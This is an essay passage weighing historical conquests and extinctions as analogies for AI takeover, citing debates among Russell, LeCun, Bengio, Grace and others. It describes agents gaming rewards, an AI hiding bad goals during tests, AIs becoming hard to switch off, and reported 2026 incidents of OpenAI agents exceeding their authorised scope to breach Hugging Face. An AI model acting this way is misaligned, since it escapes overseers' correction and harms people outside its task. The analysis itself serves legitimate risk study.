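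An AI can spread without wanting to. Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival that tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Similarly, an AI that is hard to remove from a company's daily work will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Selection can be quick when generations are short. Suppose 1 percent of AI agents have a trait that makes people copy them 10 percent more often than the rest. Agents with the trait would make up about half of all agents after 48 rounds of copying. That would take four years with a new round every month, compared with 1,200 years for 48 human generations of 25 years each.

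The weakness of this argument is that people do much of the selecting. Farmers bred cattle for tameness, and companies have good reason to avoid AI agents that deceive them. But buyers can only reject faults they notice, and they may tolerate faults that harm someone else. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. Selection is therefore most worrying where the AI's behaviour is hard to check or where it harms people other than the company using it.

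Zador and LeCun are right that AI has no evolutionary past like ours, and this makes it less likely to want what conquerors wanted. But future AI may still have other reasons to seek power.

### A stronger party that people built

AI developers choose a system's training data and objective, and can test the system before they release it. Mammoths had no such influence over what human hunters were like, nor did the Incas over the Spaniards. The sultans of Egypt came closer, because they chose their mamluks and trained them for years, but they had to start with boys who already had human desires.

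LeCun thinks AI will be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can influence people only from outside, through education and laws. He accepts that a badly designed machine could be dangerous, but compares leaving out safeguards to building cars without brakes, and asks why anyone would be so stupid.

Russell answered with an example LeCun had raised about his own employer, Facebook, which had stopped trying to maximise clicks and later stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun, since Facebook was able to change the objective. But we can't tell from it whether engineers could correct a system that was much more capable than they were and had a reason to resist.

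Yoshua Bengio suggested in the same debate that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, part of their disagreement was about how much risk is acceptable.

Small failures are common. Thorstad describes a system meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was, so it stood the red brick on end. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophes, because these systems were simple and language models understand much better what people mean. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

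Its answer is weak evidence of how a more capable system would behave. Someone can know that an act is wrong and still do it, and an AI with bad goals would have a reason to hide them during a test. Engineers also understand modern AI less well than older programs. Hendrycks's example of an older program is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and followed rules that people could inspect. Language models learn from huge amounts of data and sometimes acquire abilities that their makers didn't expect.

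Grace offers a more hopeful comparison, between learning human values and learning what faces look like. People describing a face from memory might leave out something important, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. AI might learn human values equally well from examples, and small errors might not matter much. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share the values it learned about, because its real goals could be almost anything.

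Events in 2026 gave some evidence about motive and control. In July, OpenAI's AI agents went beyond their authorised scope during a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, concluded in an August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI's own August report traced the attack to its agents, but only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a planned release. This wasn't a case of domination, because the agents never controlled anyone's fate, but they did harm without any apparent drive to dominate. OpenAI noticed late but could still stop them.

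People have also built powerful things whose goals don't quite match their own. Grace takes the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and sometimes harm the public, but few people expect them to end the world. One difference from AI is that a corporation is made up of people and can't act without them.

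### Dependence

For now, AI can't do much without people either. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) identify three ways one species can drive another extinct: competing for resources, hunting or overconsumption, and changing the environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, and it couldn't maintain itself without their help. A superintelligence, they argue, would presumably realise this and try to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

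The comparison with plants is only partly reassuring, because people depend on plants but have still cleared enormous areas of forest. Similarly, an AI that needed people to run power stations and chip factories would not need all eight billion of them.

A critic of the article replied that AI does depend on people now but may not always, and that an AI could control people while it still needed them. History supports the second point. Cortés depended on the Tlaxcalans, and Caribbean planters depended on enslaved workers. That dependence gave the stronger party a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in control.

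When a stronger group depends on a weaker one, the weaker group has power only if it can refuse to cooperate. Colonised peoples often took generations to refuse, partly because anyone who refused alone risked punishment and changed little. Workers who maintain AI systems would have a similar problem if most of them wanted to stop but none could safely stop first.

Richards and colleagues conceded that full automation would change their argument. If machines did all the mining, shipping, construction and chip-making, a superintelligence might decide that people were unnecessary or a waste of resources. They expected full automation to take a long time, because robots were improving much more slowly than software. They also thought that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

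But people have to recognise a checkpoint and be willing to stop there. A company that automates a mine will probably be thinking about the cost of copper, not about how much AI still depends on people. Suppose AI depends on 20 kinds of human work and companies automate one of them each year. After 19 years, AI would still need people to survive, but only those who do the last kind of work. That small group would be much easier to pay, persuade or threaten than the whole workforce. People could therefore lose their bargaining power well before AI stops depending on them.

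People may become more dependent on AI. Hendrycks expects AI agents to become part of power grids and financial systems, where switching them off would cause serious harm. If that happened, people could still be physically able to stop AI but unwilling to do so.

### Competition for resources

Competition for land made many past encounters worse, as in Tasmania. Bengio and colleagues compared AI to an invasive species because companies design it to do human work.

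AI doesn't need food or clean drinking water, but it does need electricity, metals, cooling and somewhere to put its computers. As in the ecological model of Neanderthals and modern humans, people and AI might coexist if their needs overlapped little enough. But energy and land are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI with very ambitious goals might want them even where people were already using them. Richards's critic suggests it might cover the land with solar panels.

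AI systems currently own no property. When a data centre uses electricity that other people want, the company that owns the data centre has bought that electricity, and when an AI takes over someone's job, the savings usually go to an employer. These are conflicts between people over who benefits from AI. Some people could lose a lot of income or resources this way without AI controlling anyone.

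Competition becomes a stronger reason to expect domination if AI systems control resources themselves and no longer need people to produce those resources. Competition is therefore closely tied to dependence, and automation makes both worse.

### Copying and speed

Modern humans may have replaced Neanderthals largely because they outnumbered them. AIs could outnumber people much faster than modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals. Raising and educating a person takes about 20 years, but a company can copy a trained AI as quickly as it can move the files, provided it has enough chips to run the copy. If the number of copies doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, while the human population would grow by less than a tenth.

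The need for chips gives people some control over this growth. They own the factories and decide how many chips to make, whereas no native people could limit the number of settlers who arrived. Grace stresses that the total amount of AI work matters too. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. If AI took a long time to get from the first level to the second, people would have time to learn how to deal with it.

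Identical copies of an AI would coordinate more easily than officers planning a coup, because the copies would probably respond to the same situation in the same way. Developers could also use this similarity, since a fault they found in one copy would be present in all the others.

Speed adds to the danger. Hendrycks says computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. If an AI could think that much faster than a person, it would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. The comparison overstates the difference if a computer needs many steps to do what a brain does in one. Even a very fast AI would have to wait for experiments, deliveries and construction. Grace expects AI to speed up research most in fields where thinking is the slowest part, which excludes much of medicine.

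Past cases suggest that time to adapt is valuable. Japan had decades to build modern industry and an army, while the Spanish captured Atahualpa in an afternoon. But slow change can also be dangerous because people may not notice it, as mammoth hunters probably didn't. AI might act very quickly in a crisis, but people could also hand over decisions to it so gradually that no single step seems important.

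### Human allies

A few hundred Spaniards could take over large states because many local people had reasons to help them. AI could find allies too, since companies profit from it, governments want it for use against their rivals, and some people may come to sympathise with it. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and can't vote but persuade people to give them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

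A few people already say they would accept or even welcome a world that AI controls. According to Hendrycks, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Google co-founder Larry Page arguing that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in evolution. Hendrycks finds these views alarming. Even if nobody held such views, Bengio pointed out in the 2019 debate, one greedy or careless person could release a dangerous AI after everyone else had learned to build it safely.

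Allies could also help the weaker side. LeCun proposed building AI systems specifically to stop other AI systems, and thought a specialised machine would always beat a general one with similar computing power. Russell found the idea frightening, and Bengio took Russell's worry to be that these defenders would be armed and might also have the wrong goals. The Tlaxcalans faced a similar problem with their Spanish allies once the Aztecs were beaten.

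If an AI has human allies, loss of control is more likely than extinction, because people have little reason to help an AI that plans to kill them. The AI could deceive them about its plans, but it would have to keep the secret from many people.

### Disease and merging

AI carries no germs, so it couldn't accidentally repeat the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. A person using AI, or an AI itself, could still cause a pandemic deliberately, but would probably need access to laboratories that people can guard.

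*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply human extinction. People live in many different places, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others. To cause extinction, something that destroyed governments and economies would also need a way to kill all the survivors.

Some displaced peoples, including the Neanderthals, have living descendants because they interbred with the people who displaced them. Humans cannot interbreed with AI, so if AI replaced humanity, people would leave no descendants unless they found a technological way to merge with it.

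AI inherits ideas and language from people because it learns from what they have written, but it could know everything about human values without sharing any of them. The survival of a people's books also doesn't help the people who wrote them, though it might comfort someone who cares mainly about human culture.

### Foresight

Hardly any of the past weaker parties knew what was coming. Mammoths couldn't have understood the threat from humans, and the Incas apparently hadn't heard what happened to the Aztecs. People today can study both cases, argue about AI before it becomes more capable than they are, and test weaker systems first. This is a large advantage, although a superintelligence could predict what people would do to stop it.

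Knowing about a danger isn't enough to prevent it. Many African rulers understood what Europeans wanted but, unlike Menelik, couldn't unite against them or get enough modern weapons. With AI, experts don't even agree on the danger. Russell and LeCun have both spent their careers studying AI, but Russell considers a serious threat obvious, while LeCun thinks people would have to be remarkably stupid to create one.

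A mistaken warning can also do harm. Richards and colleagues worry that concern about extinction will draw money and attention away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and disinformation. Some precautions address both current harms and the risk of extinction. For example, Richards and colleagues support research on manipulative AI and think almost everyone could agree to keep autonomous AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

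Precautions are harder to agree on when they would make a company lose its lead. Hendrycks expects competition to push developers to take shortcuts on safety, even if some want to be careful. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes stop when it finds a problem, but they did not require its rivals to stop too.
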